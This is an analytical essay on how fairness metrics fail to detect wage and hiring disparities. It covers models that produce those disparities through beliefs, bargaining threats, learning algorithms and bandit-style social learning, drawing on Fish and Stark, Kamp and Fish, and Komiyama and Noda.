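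The firm also satisfies counterfactual fairness, since changing someone's group would not change their offer. To prove this, Fish and Stark assume that group membership affects nothing else in the causal model. To see why this assumption matters, suppose that all 200 applicants belonged to group b, and that firms believed only this group had poor outside options. The firm would still offer everyone 1.1, but it would have offered each applicant more as a member of group a. It would therefore fail counterfactual fairness, but there would be no second group to compare for demographic parity or equalized odds.

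Fish and Stark use two simple tests for the kinds of discrimination economists usually study. If no arrow runs directly from group to decision in the causal graph, they rule out prejudice. If hires from each group generate the same surplus on average, they rule out statistical discrimination. The firm passes both tests, as well as the outcome test, which compares the productivity of the least productive hires from each group.

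Fish and Stark extend these results to a wide class of two-player games in which both sides know the rules and each other's payoffs. If such a game has a blatantly unfair equilibrium, then under mild conditions the firm has a blatantly unfair strategy that passes any one of these tests. They acknowledge that the proof is not difficult. For most of the tests, the firm treats everyone as badly as it treats one person.

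The result most undermines the use of a metric as a definition of fairness. Hardt and colleagues did not use equalized odds this way.

Group metrics can also miss unequal treatment within groups. Suppose the firm believes that 30 people in each group have poor outside options, and offers them a wage of 1.1 while offering the other 70 a wage of 1.5. The distribution of offers is the same in both groups, so demographic parity and equalized odds hold. Individual fairness detects the problem if m measures only skill, because equally skilled people get different offers.

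### When beliefs differ by group

Now suppose that everyone could earn 1.5 elsewhere, but firms and candidates believe this only of group a. They believe that members of group b could earn 1.1. The firm offers candidates what it believes they could earn elsewhere, and everyone accepts. The firm gains 0.5 from each hire in group a and 0.9 from each hire in group b. Proposition 3.1 covers this case too, but Fish and Stark's results about the metrics do not, because the offers now differ between the groups.

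What an auditor would find depends on whether the data include wages:

| Test | Data on hiring only | Data on wages |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Pass | Fail |
| Equalized odds | Pass | Fail |
| Sufficiency | Pass | Pass |
| Individual fairness | Pass | Fail, if m measures only skill |
| Counterfactual fairness | Pass | Fail, if group affects offers in the causal model |
| Test for prejudice | Pass | Pass, unless an arrow runs directly from group to offer |
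| Test for statistical discrimination | Pass | Pass |

Demographic parity and equalized odds easily detect the wage gap if the auditor records what the firm paid people. They miss it only if the auditor records just whether the firm hired them, so Fish and Stark's results don't show that these metrics can't detect disparities caused by beliefs. Sufficiency misses the gap even with data on wages, because everyone is qualified at either wage.

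The firm might argue that what candidates can earn elsewhere is a relevant difference between them. If the auditor accepted this and used the firm's estimates to measure m, members of different groups would be 0.4 apart, and the 0.4 gap in offers would satisfy individual fairness. The auditor would then be judging the firm by a standard based partly on the firm's own false belief.

Whether a firm satisfies counterfactual fairness depends on how it forms its belief about a candidate's outside wage. If it infers a low outside wage from the candidate's group, then group affects the offer and the firm fails. If it infers a low outside wage from the candidate's neighbourhood, and in the causal model the link between neighbourhood and group comes from a hidden common cause, the firm passes even though group b is still paid less.

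The last row of the table uses Fish and Stark's narrow definition of statistical discrimination, which counts only differences in surplus as grounds for it. But an outside wage is also an unseen trait that the firm predicts from group membership, so in the broader sense the firm does discriminate statistically. Unlike in Arrow's theory, nobody's skill changes, and the belief can stay false.

The firm in these examples has a job for everyone, but Fish and Stark also consider a firm that can offer only some candidates a job, at a wage of 1.5. If it is the only employer, it can hire another person only by turning away someone who has nowhere else to go, so none of its choices is blatantly unfair. They call this the natural setting for group metrics, although they suggest that the better response may be to change the market. If there are enough other employers to hire everyone, blatantly unfair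 equilibria are possible again.

### Whether the low wage is unjust

The claim that a low offer can be unfair even if everyone gets it rests on relational equality. *What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson, 1999) defends this view against egalitarians who think justice means compensating people for bad luck. Anderson argues that the aim of equality is to end oppression, meaning relationships in which some people dominate, exploit, marginalize or demean others, or use violence against them. Two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles that the other could accept. The distribution of goods still matters, partly because people need enough to avoid being at someone else's mercy. Consent doesn't show that an arrangement is just, since people can choose freely from an unjust set of options.

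Fish and Stark argue that wage bargaining is a social relationship, and that this relationship is unequal if a firm treats one candidate as worth less than another who would be just as productive. Their argument is convincing when the firm offers 0, because the candidate then does the work and is no better off than without a job, while the firm gains 2. It is hard to think of a principle that would justify this to the candidate.

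The argument is weaker for an offer of 1.1. The candidate gains something, and the firm would have paid more if it had known the market better. When two people agree on a price for a painting that neither knows to be valuable, the seller loses money but does not become the buyer's inferior. This changes if the firm knows that the market pays 1.5. It could not openly justify its offer to the candidate, because the offer works only as long as the candidate doesn't know what the market pays.

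Fish and Stark admit that there can be no hard evidence that the relationship is unfair. They add that readers don't have to accept relational equality to follow their argument, as long as they agree that something about the outcome is unjust.

Distributive theories can reach the same conclusion. Under the ideal of "luck egalitarianism", as Arneson (1999) describes it, people's prospects differ only because of their own choices or faults. Few people choose what firms believe they could earn elsewhere. In Anderson's account, Ronald Dworkin calls this kind of luck "brute luck" and distinguishes it from "option luck", the result of a deliberate gamble. Dworkin would compensate people for brute bad luck if they would have bought insurance against it, had everyone faced the same risk. Someone who did not know whether firms would think they could earn 1.1 or 1.5 elsewhere might well want such insurance.

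The theory is less clear about a candidate who could easily have checked what other firms pay, because failing to check looks more like a choice. Anderson objects that deciding such cases would require the state to make intrusive judgments about how people have used their opportunities. The two approaches also suggest different remedies. A payment of 0.4 would compensate the candidate for the loss, but the firm could still bargain the same way with the next candidate.

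The fairness metrics are narrower than the distributive theories behind them. They compare only the people in a data set with each other, while Dworkin or Arneson could also compare the candidate with equally skilled people elsewhere, or with the firm's owners, who take 90% of the surplus.

### Discrimination or exploitation

Fish and Stark call their equilibrium a distinct form of discrimination. That label fits when firms offer group b less. A firm that used race or sex to guess how little someone would accept would be engaging in disparate treatment under Title VII, even if it had no prejudice and only wanted to save money.

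The word fits less well if everyone gets 1.1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Feinberg distinguished complaints about being treated worse than others from complaints about being treated worse than one should have been. Some scholars reserve "fairness" for the first kind and call the second a matter of justice. A candidate whose colleagues are all equally underpaid has only the second kind of complaint against the firm, and "exploitation" seems a better name for it. Anderson lists exploitation as a form of oppression, and says that people who are free from it can secure the fair value of their labour.

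Fish and Stark do compare the candidate who gets the low offer with someone else, an equally qualified candidate whom everyone believes to have many options. But this second candidate is outside the firm's pool of applicants, and might apply at another time, apply to another firm, or be purely hypothetical. If the comparison is what makes the low offer unfair, an auditor could detect the unfairness with an ordinary metric by including such people in the data. If it isn't, the complaint is not about unequal treatment, and we should expect tests for unequal treatment to miss it.

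Fish and Stark could reply that the better-treated candidate may not exist. If every firm underpays everyone it believes has few outside options, no amount of data will include such a candidate for comparison. Their definition of blatant unfairness avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a better equilibrium is possible. This is a good reason to look beyond the existing metrics, but it does not show that what those metrics miss is always discrimination.

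Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates complaints about procedural fairness, or how a procedure treats individuals, from complaints about distributive justice, or who ends up with what. Hinsch argues that the only criterion for non-discrimination by a scoring system is equal predictive values across groups. An employer cannot use the false positive rate directly to estimate an applicant's risk of misclassification, because that rate is conditioned on who is really qualified, which the employer does not know. Predictive values are conditioned on the prediction, which it does know. The encyclopedia describes a similar argument by the philosopher Brian Hedden, who regards calibration within groups as necessary for fairness. Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and that no score can be calibrated for all of them unless it is perfectly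 accurate.

The firm that pays group b less hires only qualified people, so the positive predictive value is 100% in both groups and its hiring satisfies Hinsch's criterion. But the firm based wages on a prediction of what people could earn elsewhere, not of who was qualified, and that prediction was right for group a and wrong for group b. The criterion would detect the problem if it were applied to that prediction, but nobody can check the prediction while everyone accepts the firm's offers. If the firm instead predicted the lowest wage each person would accept, its predictions would be right for both groups and would also satisfy the criterion.

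Hinsch does not think passing makes the wages just. Market wages can be unjust without discrimination, either because they are too low to live on or because differences in pay have little to do with what people contribute. The second description fits a firm that pays 1.5 and 1.1 for work that produces the same surplus.

Hinsch also holds that unfair treatment is discrimination in the full sense only when many employers practice it. If only one employer refuses to hire women, it treats them unfairly, but they can find work elsewhere. In Fish and Stark's example, the underpaid candidate could earn 1.5 elsewhere, so by this reasoning one firm's low offer would not be discrimination in the full sense. But the better job is little use to the candidate, who doesn't know it is available.

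### Looking at welfare instead

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues that most fairness metrics reflect the interests of employers, because they excuse unequal treatment whenever it increases profit. Kasy supports this with a proof. Suppose a qualified worker is worth 1 to a firm, an unqualified worker is worth 0, and everyone it hires gets the same wage c, between 0 and 1. Rejecting a qualified applicant costs the firm 1 − c, and hiring an unqualified one costs it c. Let R be the average cost of these mistakes per applicant. Then

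gap in true positive rates ≤ R/min(c, 1 − c) × (1/qₐ + 1/q_b)

where qₐ and q_b are the shares of all applicants who are qualified members of groups a and b. Similar limits apply to the gaps in false positive rates and predictive values. If c is 0.5, qₐ and q_b are both 0.25, and the firm is wrong about 1% of applicants, then R is 0.005 and the gap is at most 8 percentage points. If the firm makes no mistakes, there is no gap.

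This helps explain why Fish and Stark's firm passes equalized odds when the auditor looks only at hiring. The firm hires qualified people and makes no mistakes, so neither group faces more errors than the other. But the proof assumes everyone earns the same wage, and Kasy's criticism does not carry over to an audit of pay. Offering group b 1.1 instead of 1.5 earns the firm an extra 0.4 per hire but makes it fail equalized odds in that audit, so passing would reduce its profit.

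Kasy would rather ask how decisions affect the distribution of welfare between and within groups, usually with more weight on the people who are worst off. In Fish and Stark's model the total gain is 1 whatever the wage, so adding up the gains would not show that anything was wrong. One way to give more weight to whoever has less is to add up the square roots of the gains. At a wage of 1.1 the result is √0.1 + √0.9 = 1.26, compared with √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41 at a wage of 1.5. The result is lower at the lower wage even if every candidate gets that wage.

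It would also cover cases where nobody has a false belief. Kasy warns that algorithms may offer lower wages to groups they have learned are less likely to leave over pay, for instance because people in those groups find it harder to move to another area.

Fish and Stark accept that a rule that maximizes the smaller share of the surplus would force an equal split and prevent blatant unfairness. They expect relational equality to give different answers mainly in more complex situations, where people disagree about each other's payoffs or are unsure of their own goals. In the wage model, then, relational equality changes the reason for objecting to the low offer without changing the test for finding it.

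A measure of welfare does not show why the wage is low, and the remedy depends on the reason. If the candidate is wrong about the market, information is enough, because someone who learns that other firms pay 1.5 can refuse 1.1. But Fish and Stark point out that if every firm believes a candidate has no better option, every firm will make a low offer and the belief will be true. The candidate could then visit every firm and still earn 1.1. Their formal model cannot show how a market would reach that state, because it takes the other firms' offers as given.

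## Unequal wages from threats in bargaining

Kamp and Fish model the whole market instead. In their model, what a candidate could earn elsewhere is what other firms actually pay, and everyone has correct beliefs about it. One group can still earn far less than an equally skilled group, because the threats firms and candidates make depend on who is bargaining.

### How the market works

At each time step, unmatched firms and candidates may meet. A fixed fraction p of a firm's matches are with group a, and the rest are with group b. A matched pair bargains over a surplus of 1, and a coin toss decides who makes the first offer. The other side accepts or refuses. After a refusal, either party can walk out. If neither does, they swap roles and bargain for another round. Each extra round multiplies the surplus by a discount factor δ, so with δ = 0.9 it shrinks by 10% per round.

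Anyone who opts out of bargaining goes back to the pool and waits for a new match. In Kamp and Fish's proofs, τ is the fraction of a new match's value that the person keeps, although they call it the cost of opting out. A higher τ therefore means a better outside option. If τ is 0.426, a candidate who expects to get 0.5 from a new match has an outside option of 0.213. When a pair agrees, both leave and identical newcomers replace them, so the mix of people in the market never changes.

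This removes every difference that earlier bargaining models relied on. Each pair has the same surplus, so all candidates are equally skilled. Everyone has the same δ and τ, everyone may leave, and neither side always goes first. Candidates of different types differ only in the strategies they and the firms use when they meet. Applying the model to discrimination requires assuming that the types coincide with groups such as men and women. Firms must also be able to recognize the groups, because they make a different first offer to each.

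Each strategy has two states. In the base state, the first proposer makes the customary offer and the other side accepts it. If the other side refuses the customary offer, the proposer walks out. If the proposer asks for more than is customary, the other side refuses, and both move to the threat state for the rest of the match. The side that refused then makes a counteroffer that leaves the first proposer no better off than walking out would have.

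Kamp and Fish require these strategies to form a subgame perfect equilibrium, so each planned action must be the best one available in every situation that could arise, including those that never do. This rules out empty threats. Suppose a candidate with no other options vows to refuse anything below 0.6. If the firm offered 0.3, keeping the vow would leave the candidate with nothing instead of 0.3. Such a vow can be part of a Nash equilibrium if nobody tests it, but subgame perfection excludes it. A subgame perfect equilibrium also can't rest on a false belief about the market, unlike Fish and Stark's self-confirming equilibrium, which did.

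### Theorem 1 in numbers

Let w_a and w_b be the shares of the surplus that firms keep when they hire from groups a and b. Candidates get the remaining 1 − w_a and 1 − w_b. Theorem 1 applies when τ is at most δ²/(1 + δ). Any pair of shares between 0 and 1 can then be a subgame perfect equilibrium if it stays within these limits:

upper limit for both: (1 + δ − 2τ) / (2(1 − τ))

lower limit for w_a: (1 − δ + 2τ(1 − p)w_b) / (2(1 − τp))

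lower limit for w_b: (1 − δ + 2τp·w_a) / (2(1 − τ(1 − p)))

With δ = 0.9, the theorem allows τ up to about 0.426. Suppose τ has this value and the groups are equally large (p = 0.5). Firms can then keep at most 1.048/1.148 = 0.913 from group b, which leaves its members 0.087. If firms keep that much, the lower limit for w_a is 0.489/1.574 = 0.311, so members of group a can get as much as 0.689. On the scale of the earlier wage examples, group a then earns about 1.69 and group b about 1.09 for the same work.

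These are averages over the coin toss:

| Who makes the first offer | Group a candidate gets | Group b candidate gets |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate | 0.739 | 0.137 |
| The firm | 0.639 | 0.037 |
| Average | 0.689 | 0.087 |

The firm offers 0.037 to a candidate from group b and leaves if the candidate refuses. The candidate's next match is worth 0.087 on average, and 42.6% of that is 0.037, so the candidate gains nothing by refusing. The firm's threat to leave is credible because its outside option is worth 0.261, at least as much as staying for another round.

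When the candidate goes first and asks for more than 0.137, the firm refuses and counters with 0.041. The candidate accepts, since leaving would be slightly worse. The firm keeps 0.959, which is worth 0.863 after the 10% loss. It would have kept the same amount by accepting the customary 0.137, so it loses nothing by refusing a higher demand.

Candidates from group a make the same threats against the firm. They refuse anything below 0.639, and they walk out if the firm turns down an offer of 0.261. Firms accept this because they gain nothing by leaving to wait for someone from group b. A firm that leaves may well meet another candidate from group a, and it keeps only 42.6% of what the next match is worth. That comes to 0.261, which is no more than it gets by agreeing.

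So each firm can treat group b this way because the group has a poor outside option, which is poor because every firm does the same. Kamp and Fish describe this as a consensus about strategy and compare it to landlords who all set rents with the same pricing algorithm. If enough landlords believe the algorithm gives the market rent, its output becomes the market rent.

The largest possible gap is (δ − τ)/(1 − τp), which shrinks as outside options improve. If leaving were worth nothing (τ = 0), group a could get 0.95 and group b 0.05. Raising τ to 0.426 narrows the largest gap from 0.90 to 0.60, but the theorem doesn't cover values high enough to close it. The gap also grows with the size of the favoured group. At τ = 0.426, it rises from 0.47 when almost all candidates belong to group b to 0.83 when almost all belong to group a, because a firm that mostly meets expensive candidates has a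 worse outside option.

Group b's low pay also limits what group a can earn, because firms that can hire cheaply from group b are in a stronger bargaining position with group a. If firms kept only 0.5 from group b, their outside options would be worse, and group a could get up to 0.80.

### Three audits

Suppose 100 people from each group enter this market and an auditor records only whether a firm hires them. Everyone agrees on a wage in their first match, so the selection rate and true positive rate are 100% in each group. Everyone is qualified, so there are no false positives to compare, and the market passes every test.

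Now suppose the auditor records wages. Members of group a earn 0.739 or 0.639 and members of group b earn 0.137 or 0.037, so the two distributions do not overlap. As with the wage gap in Fish and Stark's model, the market fails demographic parity and equalized odds but passes sufficiency and the test for statistical discrimination.

A third audit gives a different result because the market is in a different equilibrium. Under Theorem 1, firms can keep 0.913 from both groups. Each candidate then gets 0.087 on average, and the gap of 0.83 is between candidates and firms. Since firms treat the groups identically, every comparison between groups passes, even with complete wage data.

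| Test | Hired or not | Wages, group a favoured | Wages, both groups at 0.087 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Equalized odds | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Sufficiency | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Counterfactual fairness, if group affects strategy | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Counterfactual fairness, if it does not | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last column resembles Fish and Stark's example of a firm that makes everyone the same low offer. The candidates in that example could have earned more elsewhere if they had known, whereas the candidates here are not missing any information. This case also looks more like exploitation than discrimination, and an auditor would have to compare candidates with firms to detect it.

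### Counterfactual fairness and the arrow to strategy

Whether the wages satisfy counterfactual fairness depends on why the strategies differ. Suppose the causal model has an arrow from group to strategy, because firms and candidates use a person's group to decide which customary offer applies. Someone from group b got 0.037 because the firm went first. The coin toss that decided the order is a background factor, so the firm also goes first in the counterfactual. As a member of group a, this person would have got 0.639, so the wages violate counterfactual fairness.

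Without that arrow, offers can pass the test, as they did at the firm that inferred outside wages from neighbourhood. For example, changing a candidate's group leaves the offer unchanged if the customary offer depends on the candidate's city and only a hidden common cause links city to group.

An analyst using a path-specific version might accept the arrow but call the path fair, arguing that candidates choose how to bargain. Kamp and Fish cite research on pay gaps in which women follow social norms against negotiating for higher salaries, and one could argue that such women need only negotiate harder. In this equilibrium, negotiating harder would not work. If a member of group b copied group a and asked for 0.739, the firm would refuse, and the candidate would end up with the equivalent of 0.037 instead of 0.137. Refusing the firm's offer of 0.037 would gain nothing either. Group a's strategy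 would help the candidate only if firms responded as they do to group a. If all of group b changed strategy together, firms' outside options would change too, but a counterfactual for one person holds them fixed.

### Finding the gap and finding its cause

Kamp and Fish concede that distributional metrics could detect the wage gap between groups, but they object to the remedy these metrics suggest, which is to equalize the split. The groups were equally entitled to the surplus from the start and the gap appeared anyway, so Kamp and Fish conclude that "an intervention to equalize resources may not last".

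This is reasonable for compensation payments, which would leave the threats in place for the next candidates. But a change in what people expect could last. Kamp and Fish's proofs imply that an equal split always lies within the limits of Theorem 1. If a law forced firms to pay both groups 0.5 for long enough that everyone came to expect it, nobody would gain by departing from it after the law ended. But if people expected the old pattern to return, it could. The model doesn't include either kind of intervention, so it can't show which outcome is more likely.

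The right remedy depends on the cause of the wage gap, which a failed test on wages does not reveal. Wages of 1.69 and 1.09 could arise because employers dislike group b, because its members underestimate what other firms pay, or because of threats like these. Publishing the market wage would help only in the second case.

### How an algorithm learns an unequal split

Theorem 1 describes outcomes that can last, but not how a market would reach them. Kamp and Fish therefore study what happens when a firm and a candidate each use a learning algorithm to bargain repeatedly. In their simplified game, neither player has outside options, the number of rounds is fixed, and the firm always goes first. In the one-round version, known as the ultimatum game, the firm makes an offer while the candidate sets a minimum, and both get nothing if the offer is below the minimum.

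The algorithm is called Follow the Regularized Leader (FTRL). After each game, it works out what every possible strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual move, and adds this to a running total for that strategy. Its next strategy is the one that maximizes

total past payoff − (distance from a reference point)/M

The reference point is a strategy chosen in advance, and M controls how strongly the algorithm favors it. Offers and minimums must be multiples of 1/D, such as tenths when D = 10. Kamp and Fish make M greater than 2D, so the reference point matters only when strategies are tied. If a tie remains, the algorithm picks the highest offer or minimum.

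Suppose the firm starts by offering 0.5, while the candidate starts with a minimum of 0.2 and has a reference point of 0.7:

| Game | Firm's offer | Candidate's minimum | Candidate gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Nothing |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 and later | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After the first game, the firm learns that an offer of 0.2 would have been enough, so it offers 0.2 in the second. The candidate would have earned the same with any minimum up to 0.5, so the tie-breaking rule selects 0.5, and the second game ends without a deal. The candidate then goes back to a minimum of 0.2, which would have secured a deal both times, and the firm returns to offering 0.5 for one more game. By the fourth game, offering 0.2 every time would have earned the firm 1.6 in total, while offering 0.5 would have earned it only 1.5, so it switches to 0.2 for good.

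More generally, Theorem 4 shows that the candidate's final share in the one-round game is the lowest of the firm's first offer, the candidate's first minimum, and the candidate's reference point. A second candidate who started with a minimum of 0.5 would have ended up with 0.5 from the same firm. The result also depends on the tie-breaking rule. If ties went to the lowest number, the candidate in the table would eventually get nothing, because the candidate's minimum would fall to zero and the firm would lower its offer to match.

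With two rounds, a candidate who refuses the first offer can make a counteroffer, so both sides can learn to make threats. Theorem 5 guarantees that the algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium if both sides initially prefer to settle in the first round and their first-round reference points are high enough, but it does not give a formula for the final split.

Example 6 shows how far apart the results can be. The discount factor is 0.9, and the firm learns to bargain separately with two candidates, starting with an offer of 0.5 to each. If D is 20, one candidate starts with a minimum of 0.05 and ends up with 0.05, while the other starts with a minimum of 0.95, plans to offer the firm almost nothing in the second round, and ends up with 0.95. In general, changing only the candidate's starting strategy moves the result from 1/D to (D − 1)/D.

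In both cases, the firm starts by changing its offer to match the candidate's original minimum, and the candidate raises or lowers the minimum to 0.5. The candidate who started low then no longer gets a first-round deal, and the tie-breaking rule has set the second-round counteroffer to give the firm everything, so this candidate gets nothing until the minimum falls back to 0.05.

For the candidate who started high, the firm tries to force a second round by cutting its first offer. The candidate responds with a tiny counteroffer, so the firm goes back to offering 0.5. But the candidate now prefers the second round and raises the minimum to 0.95 to reach it. The firm gives in, because keeping 0.05 now is worth as much as the tiny counteroffer later.

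These outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the threats in them need not be credible. In the second case, the firm ends up planning to refuse anything less than the whole surplus in the second round. If the game reached that round, the firm would get nothing.

Kamp and Fish also ran simulations of the two-round game with D = 16, including starting strategies that Theorem 5 does not cover. The algorithms always reached a Nash equilibrium within 300 games, usually an unequal one. Firms that started with high first offers got fairly stable results. Firms that started with low first offers averaged less than half the surplus if they would also accept little in the second round, and about half or more otherwise.

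One weakness is that Kamp and Fish proved two attractive properties for two different versions of FTRL. The version that converges in Theorems 4 and 5 is not "no-regret", meaning that its average payoff is not guaranteed to approach that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, so it is less clear why anyone would use it. *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games* (Kamp, Liebman and Fish, 2025) addresses this by proving that a no-regret version gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game from any starting strategies. This version measures distance from the reference point differently and can mix strategies at random.

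The proven limit on how long this takes is extremely large, but in simulations 8,000 games were always enough. Workers got between 0.05 and 0.8 of the surplus across all settings. In one set of runs where neither side's reference point favoured any particular offer, the worker's share ranged from 0.13 to 0.33, depending only on how the two sides started.

### How likely these outcomes are

Theorem 1 allows an equal split, a gap in favour of either group, and low pay for everybody, and it gives no reason to expect one of these more than another. The most extreme splits also look unlike what people do in experiments. Kamp and colleagues report that people making the offer in ultimatum games generally give the other person 20% to 50%, whereas firms in the worked example give group b 4% when they go first.

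The range of outcomes also depends on who can leave and when. The theorem adapts a result from *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options* (Ponsatí and Sákovics, 1998), where both sides can leave after any refusal. Watson, in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, contrasts this with an older model by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, in which only the person who has just refused an offer can leave. In the older model, the outcome is close to an equal split unless someone's outside option is worth more than an equal share. The wage gap in the hiring example therefore depends on the proposer being able to leave after a refusal, before hearing a counteroffer. Nobody's outside option in that example can exceed 0.426, so under the older rule both groups would get about half.

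The wage gap may also require strategies that depend on what happened earlier in the match. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who faces two buyers. If the buyers value the item at 10 and 4, the standard prediction is a price of about 5 when everyone is patient. Subgame perfect equilibria allow any price from 5 to 10, but the standard prediction holds if strategies can depend only on the current state of the game. Kamp and Fish's threat state depends on history, and they do not examine whether the wage gap would remain under this restriction.

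*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) offers some evidence on which outcomes a population would drift towards. In its model, pairs of agents meet at random and each demands 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. If the demands add up to more than 100%, both get nothing. Agents remember what their recent opponents demanded and usually choose the best reply to those demands, but occasionally choose at random. Some have a visible mark, such as a certain eye colour, that has no economic significance.

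Agents with one mark may do better in a few early encounters by chance. Others come to expect this and demand less from them, which makes the expectation correct. Axtell and colleagues show that in the very long run, society is more likely to be near equal sharing than near a discriminatory norm. But a discriminatory norm can last an extremely long time, and that time grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories. Such norms cannot arise if agents have no visible marks. Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenberd and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games* that, in this line of research, social categories create unequal equilibria that would be impossible without them.

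### Whether a different starting strategy is an asymmetry

The candidates in Example 6 have the same skill but different starting strategies, so one could object that they were never symmetric. Kamp and Fish suggest that starting strategies might reflect a negotiator's aggression, past experience of bargaining, or information about other options. If these differ between groups, the groups differed in bargaining position before learning began. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) defines discrimination as different treatment of ostensibly equal agents based solely on their observable identities, and notes that one often has to specify in what ways the agents must be equal. The firm in Example 6 starts with the same strategy against both candidates and adapts to what each one does, so it does not respond to identity.

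The objection is weaker against Theorem 1. A member of group b who adopted group a's strategy would not get group a's wage, so the gap does not come from the candidate's behaviour alone. When the groups are the same size, swapping their names also produces an equally good equilibrium, so nothing in the model favours group a. The theorem does not explain why the market settled on one equilibrium rather than the other.

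Axtell and colleagues' answer is chance, which requires no initial difference between the groups. But Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, reworked their model with more elaborate assumptions about how agents think, and concluded that it predicts that existing biases will grow stronger and remain stable over the long term, rather than that classes will emerge. If that is right, a small initial bias would still be needed.

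Kamp and colleagues' simulations suggest that people may instead choose their starting strategies with the final result in mind. They treated this choice as a game in its own right. In two of the three settings they highlight, the most the worker could guarantee was 0.2 of the surplus, leaving 0.8 for the firm. If two groups of workers in the same position both chose this way, each would get 0.2. The gap between the groups would disappear, but the firm would still get four times as much as the worker in each bargain.

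## Disparities that arise while systems learn

After each bargaining game, the Follow the Regularized Leader algorithm can calculate what every other offer would have earned. Employers rarely get such complete feedback because they learn little about the people they turn away, so their hiring decisions determine which data they collect. If a few early hires from one group happen to perform poorly, a firm can underestimate that group, hire fewer people from it, and fail to collect the data that would correct the mistake.

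### A market that learns from its own hires

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) treats hiring as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide plays between trying out machines (exploration) and playing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation).

In the model, firms hire one after another, one worker each. Several people apply in each round, and the firm sees each applicant's group and characteristics, such as a test score. With a single score,

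skill = θ × score + luck

where θ is the amount of skill that each point on the test represents. Scores have the same distribution in both groups, and so does luck, and θ is the same too. But firms don't know θ. They estimate it separately for each group, using the shared records of everyone hired so far. Komiyama and Noda defend the separate estimates on the grounds that the same evidence can mean different things in different groups, for example because customs for writing reference letters differ. No firm is prejudiced, and each hires the applicant with the highest predicted skill.

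The process starts with a few hires from each group, fixed in advance. Suppose θ is really 1, scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and luck also has a standard deviation of 2. The first two hires from group b both score 3, but their skill averages 0.9 instead of 3. Luck this bad or worse occurs about 7% of the time. Firms now estimate that θ is only 0.3 for group b, while their estimate for group a is correct. They predict a skill of 2.4 for an applicant from group b who scores 8, so they prefer anyone from group a who scores more than 2.4.

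An underestimate of group b can last because it prevents the hires that would correct it. If firms overestimated the group, they would hire its members, see them perform worse than expected, and lower their estimate. Komiyama and Noda use the term "perpetual underestimation" for cases where firms never hire from a group again after the initial hires.

The underestimate lasts longer when applicants from group b face more competitors from group a. If one person from each group applies in each round, the applicant from group b is still hired about 16% of the time, because some applicants from group a have very low scores. These hires add data, and the estimate for group b moves towards 1. If ten people from group a apply for every one from group b, the applicant from group b is hired about once in 400,000 rounds.

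Komiyama and Noda prove general versions of both results. They measure losses by regret, the total skill firms lose by not always hiring the applicant whose score and group really predict the most skill. When each round has one applicant from each group, regret grows at most in proportion to √N, where N is the number of firms, apart from factors that grow much more slowly. The average loss per firm therefore shrinks towards zero as N grows. When each round has one applicant from group b and more than log₂ N from group a, there is a substantial chance of perpetual underestimation, and regret grows roughly in proportion to N.

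With 1,000 firms, log₂ N is about 10, so the theorem requires at least ten applicants from group a for each one from group b, an imbalance the paper describes as small. That ratio is plausible if group b is a small ethnic minority, but not for men and women in most occupations. In simulations with 1,000 rounds and 4,000 runs, perpetual underestimation was rare when two people from each group applied per round, and became more frequent as the number from group a rose to 10, 30 and 100.

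The groups in this model are equally skilled, but a smaller group supplies fewer examples, one of the usual asymmetries, so the lasting disparity does not come from fully symmetric data. The disparity also requires firms to estimate θ separately for each group. A firm that ignored group membership would pool the data, and two unlucky hires would soon make little difference.

### What equalized odds would show

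Suppose that ten people from group a and one from group b apply in each round, and that an auditor counts anyone with a skill of at least 4 as qualified. About 36% of each group meet this standard. If the auditor somehow knew everyone's skill, the result would depend on when the audit took place:

| Stage | Whom firms hire | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hires | A fixed number from each group, in proportion to its size | Equal rates on average, but too few cases to be sure |
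| Underestimation | Almost nobody from group b | Fail, with both rates close to zero for group b |
| Intervention to encourage hiring from group b | Possibly more of group b than its share of applicants | May fail in group b's favour |
| After firms have learned θ | The best applicant, whatever their group | Pass |

A real auditor would again have no new labels for group b while firms were not hiring from it. Using the firms' own predictions instead would hide the problem. An applicant from group b needs a score above 13 for a predicted skill of 4, which is about five standard deviations above average, so almost nobody in the group would count as qualified and nearly every rejection would look correct.

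In the training example based on Arrow's theory, hiring a few people from group b at random would only have confirmed that 5% of the group were qualified. Here it would show that 36% are qualified, and the new data would start to correct the firms' estimate.

Komiyama and Noda call most fairness constraints, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, "not meaningful" for symmetric workers, because any rule whose regret grows slowly enough eventually satisfies demographic parity. This is a reason not to impose such constraints on firms that are learning successfully, but the metrics can still help test whether a firm is doing so. A selection rate near zero for group b would expose the failure without any labels. Counterfactual fairness would also detect it, since an applicant from group b with a score of 8 would have a much better chance in group a, but none of these tests would show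 that two unlucky hires were the cause.

### Paying firms to explore

A single firm has little reason to risk hiring applicants from group b, because other firms get most of the benefit from the new data. Komiyama and Noda therefore consider a subsidy based on the upper confidence bound, a standard method for bandit problems. This method rates each applicant at the highest skill reasonably consistent with the data.

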